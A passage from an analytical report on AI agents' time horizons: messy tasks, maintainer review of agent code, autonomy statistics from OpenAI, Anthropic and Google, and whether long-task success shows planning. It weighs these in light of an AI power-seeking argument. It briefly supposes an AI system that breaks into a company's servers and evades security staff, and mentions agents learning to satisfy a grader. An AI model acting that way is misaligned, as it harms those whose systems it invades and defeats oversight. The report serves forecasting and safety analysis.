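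Estimating a horizon also requires a success rate. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but usually don't list all the ones they attempted. If a model solved one problem out of 200, its success rate was roughly what a 27-hour horizon would predict for a 10,000-hour task. If it solved one out of two, its horizon in mathematics would be vastly longer. The published proofs show that models can produce results that years of human effort did not, but they don't show how often models succeed.

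METR cites a remark by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years, because a person might need that long to find equally good moves. A system could therefore have a horizon of years in one narrow domain without being able to plan outside it.

### The domains that power-seeking depends on

Researchers have measured a trend in task length for hacking, one of the skills that Carlsmith says bring power. METR's suite partly covers research, another of these skills, because it includes machine learning research problems. GPQA doesn't cover it, since answering science questions isn't research. There seem to be no comparable measurements of task length for persuading people, acquiring resources or outmanoeuvring opponents.

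A time horizon for persuasion would be hard to produce, because time horizons rely on tasks getting harder as they take people longer, and there is little reason to expect this of persuasion. Asking for a password takes a few seconds, and whether it works depends mostly on who is asked. Winning over a major donor may take a charity a year, but most of that time is spent waiting.

Opponents add another difficulty because they adapt. A chess game against a beginner can take as long as one against a grandmaster. Breaking into an undefended network may take an expert eight hours, but the same work could be useless against a security team that notices the intrusion in the second hour. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber ranges, which should provide some of the missing evidence.

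The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring resource acquisition because it consists of work that people paid for, so an agent that completed it reliably could earn money. But the agent doesn't have to find clients, win their trust, negotiate a price or decide what to do with the proceeds, all of which a plan to accumulate resources would involve. Business simulations cover more of these steps, but their score is profit, not task length.

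### One general ability or training on checkable tasks

These domains have no direct measurements, so any forecast depends on an assumption about what drives progress. If models are getting better at reasoning and acting in general, the software trend is a reasonable guide to persuasion and strategy, even if the starting levels differ. If the trend comes mostly from training on tasks that a program can check, domains without such checks could fall further behind.

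The similar growth rates in METR's survey seem to support a general ability. But METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Performance on science questions, mathematics, code and computer use might have improved quickly for that reason. Driving was the only domain where METR used data from everyday use instead of a benchmark, and it had by far the slowest growth. One exception is weak evidence, though, and the data came from Tesla drivers who may have used the software mainly where they trusted it. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

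Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of its evidence came from programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for a general ability, because people judge its results and most of the work isn't code. A sixfold rise in scores over eight months would be hard to explain if progress were confined to tasks that can be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR's reviewers also saw models get better at designing AI tests over a year, although the designs were still not useful.

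Comparisons between leading models suggest that models good at software are also good at mathematics, but that companies' different choices are enough to change which model leads. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable leads in software by 167 to 164, while Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics.

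A high general score doesn't guarantee good work elsewhere, either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The same two models scored highest, averaging 65% of the available marks. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

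The most likely explanation is that a shared ability raises performance nearly everywhere, while training on checkable tasks makes some domains improve much faster. The software trend would then be a poor guide to when agents will be good at persuasion or strategy, but a better guide to whether they will improve at all. This unevenness would also give little lasting protection, because some of the outcomes that matter for power are easy to check. A program can read a bank balance or detect whether an intruder controls a server as easily as it can run a test on code. Such training is difficult because real-world attempts are slow and expensive and can do damage, but good simulations would remove much of that difficulty.

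## Messy tasks and work judged by human reviewers

The tasks behind METR's time horizons are tidier than most real work, even in software. Kwa and colleagues compared the messier tasks in METR's suite with the tidier ones to test how much this matters. METR later had people review agent-written code that automatic tests had already scored, and the reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed.

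### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and to make it harder for AI. Two contractors and a researcher then recorded which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has, so it can range from 0 to 16. The features are of roughly four kinds:

| Kind | Features |
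|---|---|
| Unforgiving surroundings | The environment changes by itself; a limited resource runs out; starting over is difficult; irreversible mistakes are likely; effects are hard to trace to their causes; opponents exploit weaknesses; the agent must coordinate several things in real time |
| Unclear success | A program can't do all the scoring; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must meet unstated requirements; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
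| Realism and unfamiliarity | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the agent must seek out information; the situation is new |
| Changes to the agent | The agent must modify itself or build its own tools; the agent must permanently improve itself |

Some of the definitions are quite exact. For example, a task has likely irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak performer with the right background has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score through a mistake in the first half of the work.

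The 56-minute data-conversion task described earlier is tidy. A program scores it, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and an agent that writes a bad script can delete it and start again. The agent can also check its output against the example files. The task has perhaps two of METR's messiness features, because it resembles a real job and the agent must work out the conversion rules.

In a messier task called "blackbox", the agent has to identify a hidden function by testing it. Each test uses up a limited supply that the agent can't get back, so wasting tests early could permanently lower its score. This is an unusual constraint on gathering information, and the agent can't check its answer without using more of the supply. The task has about six messiness features by this count, though METR's own labels may differ. Kwa and colleagues found "blackbox" to be one of the hardest tasks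 of its length for AI.

The average HCAST or RE-Bench task had a messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### How messiness affects success

Messier tasks also tend to be longer. To separate the two effects, METR predicted each task's success rate from its length and checked whether messier tasks fell short of the prediction. On HCAST, each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

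Near a 50% success rate, a drop of 8.1 points is equivalent to making a task about 1.45 times as long, assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6. Four extra messiness features would be equivalent to making it 4.5 times as long. If the pattern continued up to the messiness of a research paper, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would have a horizon of 20 minutes to 3 hours on research papers. METR has no tasks that messy, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

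The 8.1-point figure may be too high. METR chose features it already suspected were hard for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect and makes it a poor guide to later models. Another appendix of the paper defines the shortfall as a fraction of the predicted success rate. Under that definition, a task with a predicted rate of 50% would lose only about four points per feature.

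An experiment with a single task suggests that messiness can even help. Agents had to find a fact in a collection of files, and METR made this harder by giving the files meaningless names and leaving the name of the relevant report out of the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24. By METR's curve, this should have lowered the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. METR made only about a hundred runs, so the rise could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the expected fall.

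*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts to test several other hypotheses about why agents do better on some tasks than others, and found almost no support for any of them. Its author mostly blames the limits of the data and the method, but came to think that simple, measurable features of tasks may not explain the differences well.

Success rates rose about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, both groups gained 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. But equal gains in percentage points don't always mean equal gains in horizon. At METR's usual slope, raising the success rate from 20% to 60% takes about 3 doublings of the horizon, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes about 3.7.

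If the trends for tidy and messier tasks are parallel, messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. The illustrative gap for research papers is 3.2 to 6.4 doublings, or roughly one to two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But the messier tasks METR tested were only moderately messy, so the comparison is weak evidence about tasks with 10 or 15 messiness features.

### Automatic tests and human review

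A program can rarely decide whether real-world work is good enough. METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same agent-written code with automated tests and by human review. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a ReAct scaffold, attempted each task several times without seeing the tests the programmers had written for their own solutions.

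The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. Its one-hour horizon implies a pass rate of about 44% on tasks of this length, so the tasks' core logic was not unusually hard. METR's researchers then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge into the project's official code.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
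|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as hard-to-read code | 7 | 2 |

Every submission had at least three of these five problems. Except for wrong core functions, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them, though only four submissions passed, which is a very small sample.

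For one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji made of several characters. Its code passed 26 thorough tests, but it didn't use a function that the project already had for part of the job, included unnecessary checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate was 26 minutes for submissions that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15 submissions. On average, fixing a submission that had passed would take about a third as long as doing the task from scratch. These are rough estimates by METR's researchers, who had not written the original code.

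### What maintainers accepted

METR's own researchers might have been stricter or more lenient than the people who run such projects. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. All three appear in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real programming problems that scores each proposed change with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of these problems.

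The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same problems, without being told who wrote each change. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them at the time. The maintainers would now accept only 68% of them. Most of the human changes were nearly good enough, and on average the maintainers rated them 90% of the way to an acceptable solution. Rejection therefore depends partly on the reviewer's taste, which a fair comparison has to allow for.

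METR made that allowance by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model that had 34% of its changes accepted by maintainers scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR counted a change as accepted if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

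METR also calculated time horizons from the two kinds of judgement:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The gap in the table is more reliable than the individual figures. SWE-bench's problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR often had to extend the curves beyond the data. It also counted every problem labelled "under 15 minutes" as taking about four minutes, although contractors had needed about 33 minutes on a sample of four. The maintainer horizons also don't appear to be adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human code. An agent as good as the original programmers would have succeeded only 68% of the time, which makes the 50% mark harder to reach.

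### Lack of ability or lack of instructions

Agents may fail review because they can't do the work well enough, or because they weren't told the project's standards or given a chance to revise. Developers could fix much of the second problem by writing better instructions, but fixing the first would require better models.

METR does not claim that the maintainer study shows a limit on ability, because each agent submitted its work only once, while human programmers usually revise theirs in response to comments. METR thinks that better instructions could probably fix many of the code quality problems. *Separating signal from noise*, by OpenAI, adds that the tasks in such benchmarks often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The task description, the accepted solution and the tests therefore don't always match, and an agent that sees only the description may lack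 information the original programmer had.

The differences between models also suggest that much of the gap has little to do with problem-solving ability. GPT-5 passed the automatic tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers found its code quality substantially worse. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Writing code that maintainers like may be partly a habit that a model can learn in training without getting much better at solving problems.

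Maintainers also rejected some changes for reasons other than style. These changes had passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. In METR's 2025 study, the agent was instructed to run any automatic formatting checks the project had, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had formatting or typing errors. On one task, a maintainer had commented on which existing code to imitate and where to put the new tests, but the agent's solution still missed a case that the human solution covered, and its tests were inadequate.

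Agents could also have found many of the standards themselves. Both projects in the 2025 study are well documented and hold their discussions in public, and METR judged that no task required private knowledge. The agent's instructions didn't mention documentation but did say to search the project for context if anything was unclear. Kwa and colleagues saw agents neglect this kind of search in other tasks. When agents were told where to find the manual for a piece of software, they usually guessed how the software worked and read the manual only after an error.

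Missing instructions probably explain part of the gap, but so does agents' failure to look for a project's standards. A good programmer who joins a project reads some of the existing code before adding to it. Properly separating the two explanations would require giving agents the maintainers' comments and counting how many rounds of revision they need. METR suggests a similar study that would compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished change.

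### Whether the gap is closing

The maintainer study found no sign that the gap between automatic tests and maintainer review was closing by late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 12 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when measured by automatic tests, but only 4 times when measured by maintainer review. Models' adjusted scores also rose by 9.6 points a year less under maintainer review than under the tests.

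Neither figure is strong evidence that the gap was widening. The slower improvement in scores is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, if one counts only models that were the best at their release. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores. METR considers the difference in horizon growth rates too uncertain to take seriously.

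Models improved in 2026 on work that people judge, such as the test designs that Kinniment and colleagues collected and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But neither source compares human and automatic scores for the same work, and the newest model in the maintainer study dates from September 2025.

METR suggested in 2025 that the gap is less likely to last if language models can reliably grade qualities such as good documentation, because developers could then train agents on those qualities too. If the models graded poorly, agents would learn to satisfy the grader without producing work that people want.

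### Which messiness requires planning

The messiness features that require the most planning are irreversible mistakes and limited resources, because the agent has to work out the likely consequences of an action before taking it. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, an agent can often succeed by trial and error, without predicting much.

Suppose a hidden switch turns on at some whole number from 1 to 1,000, and an agent can test any number to see whether the switch is on. Testing the numbers in order could take 999 attempts, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes at most 10. Both methods find the answer and score the same if tests are unlimited, but an agent with only 10 tests has to choose each one based on what it will reveal.

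Opponents and changing surroundings also reward planning, because the agent has to predict changes it doesn't cause itself. Effects that are hard to trace test whether its model of the world is accurate. By contrast, hidden scoring rules and unstated requirements mostly test taste, or knowledge of what a particular person wants. The need to seek out information is somewhere in between, because an agent may lack a fact only because nobody supplied it, but deciding which facts to look for before acting is part of planning.

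METR's original suite has little of the messiness that requires planning. The task environments are mostly static and few tasks involve a scarce resource, although five require code that can withstand an opponent. Kwa and colleagues report the effect of the total messiness score, not of each feature, so the drop of 8.1 points per feature is weak evidence of how agents would cope with this kind of messiness.

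The studies of human review are even weaker evidence about planning, because most of the problems they found concern documentation, formatting and readability. The main exception is code that breaks another part of the project, since an agent has to foresee the effects of a change to avoid this. Human review matters a great deal to whether companies can use agents' work, but it matters less to the power-seeking argument, because an AI system that wrote code to gain power would not need a maintainer to approve its style.

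But such a system would face much of the messiness that METR's tasks lack. After breaking into a company's servers, for example, it might not know whether a password had changed in a routine update or because security staff had noticed the intrusion. An agent that relied on trial and error could do well on METR's suite and still fail quickly in that situation.

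## Task length in real use

Agents working on a company's own research face unwritten standards and changing conditions that METR's tasks mostly lack. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. If METR's usual curve applies, an agent with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November should complete about 88% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The difficulty of real work probably explains part of the gap, but OpenAI's researchers also chose the tasks themselves, the human times were estimates, and a success counted only if nobody stepped in.

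### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

Success rates rose on longer tasks too, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged from researchers' sessions with coding agents whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November figures, so some details may have changed.

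Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the reported success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear tasks are probably not a random sample, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is good.

The two length bands allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, fitting METR's logistic curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of five months. The slopes are 0.69 for March and 0.46 for October, on either side of METR's usual 0.6. Extra length therefore seems to lower success at OpenAI about as much as it does on METR's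 tasks, although a curve fitted to two points is imprecise.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 22%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to three fifths, the overall rate rises to 46% without any change in the agents.

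Changes in which tasks researchers delegated could also have hidden progress. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often than before. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the shift to longer tasks, but not for a shift to harder tasks of the same length.

Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks unaided, the success rate counting tasks completed with help was above 26%. Someone deciding whether to use the agents would probably care more about the higher rate.

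However, an intervention doesn't prove the agent would have failed without it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why people interrupted Claude Code. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. A rate of unaided success can therefore understate what agents would have achieved without interruption.

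### Different kinds of work in one company

Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. At METR's usual slope, making a task 16 times as long would be expected to lower the success rate from 79% to 25%. In October, agents' success rate was only 11 percentage points lower in the table's longer band than in its shorter one.

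The two kinds of work may also differ in length, so this may be weaker evidence than it appears that the kind of work matters more than its length. If a typical monitoring task took 15 minutes and a typical piece of serving code took four hours, length alone could explain the whole gap. Separating the two explanations would require success rates for both kinds of work on tasks of similar length.

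Monitoring is also hard to time. A training run can last for days, while the person monitoring it looks at a few charts every hour. The task might count as 20 minutes of work or several days, depending on whether one includes the waiting.

Even if part of the spread comes from length, a manager wondering whether an agent can do a particular job should probably ask what the job is before asking how long it takes. Length is more useful for predicting average performance over a large, varied set of tasks, which is how METR uses it.

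OpenAI also has some evidence of success that doesn't depend on a classifier. Its staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other channel staffed by people where the requests had gone instead. This doesn't show how long the tasks were, but researchers would presumably have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents' fixes hadn't worked.

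### How long agents run, and who steers them

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical turn is under a minute, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could work more independently than people let them.

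If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does nearly four hours of human work in a 45-minute turn. That is not far below the roughly five-hour horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time. Anthropic warns against comparing the two measures directly, since METR's agents work without human interaction or real consequences.

Total running time can also grow because people run more agents at once, even if no task gets longer. By October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

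Experience changes how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble. A change in turn length may therefore reflect a change in the users as much as in the agent. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February.

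The agent often ends a turn itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 12% of stops it needed a password, token or other access. An agent on METR's suite can't ask anyone, so it must guess or fail. Being able to ask makes real tasks easier to complete but shortens the time an agent works alone.

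Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. They came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each, so the sample follows few users for long. These sessions were also interactive, with a person available to give directions.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. They did so more often when the request required greater expertise. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, so these data provide little evidence about long research projects.

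Google DeepMind reports much less autonomy in its own programming. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes in October still needed a human to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, while Google counted code changes in general. If programmers delegated a quarter of all changes in full, and agents finished 46% of those unaided, people would still have been involved in 88% or 89% of all changes. Google also counts a change that needed a single hint the same as one that needed an afternoon of rewriting, and it doesn't break the figure down by task length.

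Anthropic uses another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so one eight-hour task counts as much as sixteen half-hour ones. The figure therefore depends heavily on the estimated length of the longest tasks, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind it.

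### Trials that assign the work at random

A randomised trial can remove some of these selection effects. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

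The trial measured how AI affected people's speed, not what agents could complete alone, but its tasks were the kind that time horizons are supposed to describe. METR's study of automatic tests and human review used two projects that METR considered representative of those in the trial. An agent's code often passed the tests but still needed substantial repairs, which helps explain how an agent with a one-hour horizon could waste an expert's time. The programmers in the trial also misjudged how much AI helped them, so any study that relies on such estimates may be unreliable.

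The trial's result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns the models of early 2025. METR began a larger follow-up later that year and reported in early 2026 that its estimates had shifted toward a speed-up, but that selection effects had made them unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others took part but held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task had taken.

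Withholding tasks from a trial can hide even a large benefit from AI. Suppose each of a programmer's tasks takes two hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 30 minutes but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 37.5% of the programmer's total time. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, METR will measure no saving. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after the programmer has chosen the tasks.

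In the later study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and eight hours of active working time to do it. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

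This design prevents people from choosing tasks that suit the model. Because everyone gets a model, it also avoids the need to find people willing to work without AI, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with none. The pilot covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. It also tests people and models together, so a 1.8-fold speed-up for the pair doesn't mean that Fable 5's own horizon is 1.8 times as long.

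### Why usage figures and benchmark horizons differ

Some of the difference between OpenAI's figures and METR's may come from whose time they count. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI may be estimating how long its own researchers, who know the code, would need. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying the rough 2.2-hour horizon calculated above by that gap gives 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's time, with METR's 27 hours near the middle. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the gap comes from only four problems and OpenAI's estimates may not assume familiarity with the code. But it shows that the two results could differ by a factor of 12 without contradicting each other.

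Errors in the estimates can also put tasks in the wrong band. METR's estimates of task length can be off by a factor of four, while each of OpenAI's bands spans only a factor of two. If OpenAI's estimates are no better, many tasks are misplaced. Short, easy tasks placed in a longer band raise its success rate, and long, hard tasks placed in a shorter band lower its success rate, so length seems to affect success less than it does.

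Success rates can be lower in real use than on benchmarks when failed attempts waste little time. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result. If failures are easy to spot, the attempt saves time on average as long as its chance of success is above about 8%. Researchers should then delegate many tasks that they expect the agent to fail, so a low success rate may reflect sensible use. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that respondents found agents useful despite a 46% success rate.

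Where failures have serious consequences, people have the opposite incentive and delegate only what they trust agents to do. This raises the success rate but provides little evidence of how agents would do on harder tasks. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. So real use, like METR's suite, contains few situations in which an agent can't undo a mistake. But they may not be rare over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one.

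Companies also decide what to measure and publish about their own products. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the rough curve for October extends that far, OpenAI's agents would complete only about one in six three-day tasks without help. That estimate is compatible with the announcement, since the definition allows human direction and doesn't set a success rate. Outside assessments also have limits. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October, it found that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

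These records contain the least evidence about the part of research that requires the most planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment, and they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that OpenAI had sampled. They said that by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate some of the key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The low share of planning may reflect the researchers' habits as well as the agents' limits, because an agent that is rarely asked to choose a direction has few chances to show whether it can.

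## Whether completing long tasks shows planning

Benchmark scores and usage records show what agents finished, but rarely how the agents decided what to do. Anyone who treats a longer time horizon as a sign of more planning is therefore relying on an inference with four premises:

1. Longer tasks contain more decisions that depend on one another.
2. To get those decisions right, an agent has to choose actions for their expected effects.
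3. An agent that chooses actions this way is planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it pursues an objective on the basis of a model of the world.
4. The ability carries over to the objectives and surroundings that the power-seeking argument concerns.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. The others are claims about tasks and agents, and any of them could be false.

### Four test cases

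Copying a thousand paper forms into a database takes a person about 33 hours at two minutes a form, which is longer than the longest time horizon METR has measured. But nothing on one form affects how to copy the next, so an agent could finish the job without planning. METR tries to exclude work that many people could share, which rules out the forms. But some tasks that can't be divided among people also require no decisions, such as when a fixed rule determines each step from the one before.

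A short task can require a lot of planning. A chess player may need only five minutes to find a combination that gives up a queen and forces checkmate eight moves later. This doesn't contradict any of the premises, which are about inferring planning from long tasks and not the reverse, but it means that a short horizon is poor evidence that an agent can't plan.

An agent can also complete a long task because it remembers the solution. A programmer might need eight hours to work out an algorithm that appeared many times in a model's training data. The model can write it down without working out how its parts depend on one another. Few real tasks require only recall, since an agent usually has to recognize which solution fits and adapt it. Researchers can test for recall by changing a task so that the remembered answer no longer works.

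Finally, the scaffold can supply the plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) gives an extreme example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as temporary space and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. A person making one move every two seconds would need about 580 hours.

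The MAKER system prompts a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The scaffold collects at least three answers, discards any that are too long or badly formatted, and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

Voting makes this possible. If each answer is correct with probability *p* and the scaffold requires a lead of *k* votes, it accepts the correct answer with probability

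$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

even if all the wrong answers agree with one another. With one wrong answer in a thousand and a lead of three votes, the scaffold accepts a wrong move about once in a billion steps, which gives it a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle. Without voting, it would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

### Whether the whole system plans

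One could reply that it doesn't matter which part of a system does the planning, since Carlsmith requires only that the whole system's behaviour be predictable from its objectives and beliefs. Showing that a behaviour consists of simple rules or habits doesn't rule out planning either, because, as Carlsmith points out, all complex thought consists of many much simpler steps.

This is a good reply to anyone who looks inside a language model, finds only simple operations and concludes that it can't plan. But it doesn't make MAKER a planner. A planner should usually switch to a different action if that would serve its objective better, which a system that only follows a fixed strategy won't do.

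The standard strategy for the Tower of Hanoi with an even number of disks shows the difference between following a rule and planning toward a goal. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. With two disks stacked on the first peg, it solves the puzzle in three moves. But if the large disk starts on the first peg and the small one on the second, it cycles through the same six positions forever, although two moves would solve the puzzle. In that case, an observer could predict the system's moves correctly from the rule but not from the goal.

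People chose MAKER's strategy. If another language model had worked it out, the two models together could count as a planner on Carlsmith's account. That would be a small change, because Meyerson and colleagues used the strategy that language models most often suggest when they aren't given one.

METR's scaffolds don't include solutions to the tasks, so the agents have to find a workable series of steps or remember one. Passing a task is some evidence of planning, but a single score can't show whether the agent would have acted differently if the task had required it.

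### Following a supplied plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how far models get when someone else has done all the planning. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying the steps out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the matching numbers and add them to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan (the words to look up) and all the knowledge required (the dictionary), the model only had to execute.

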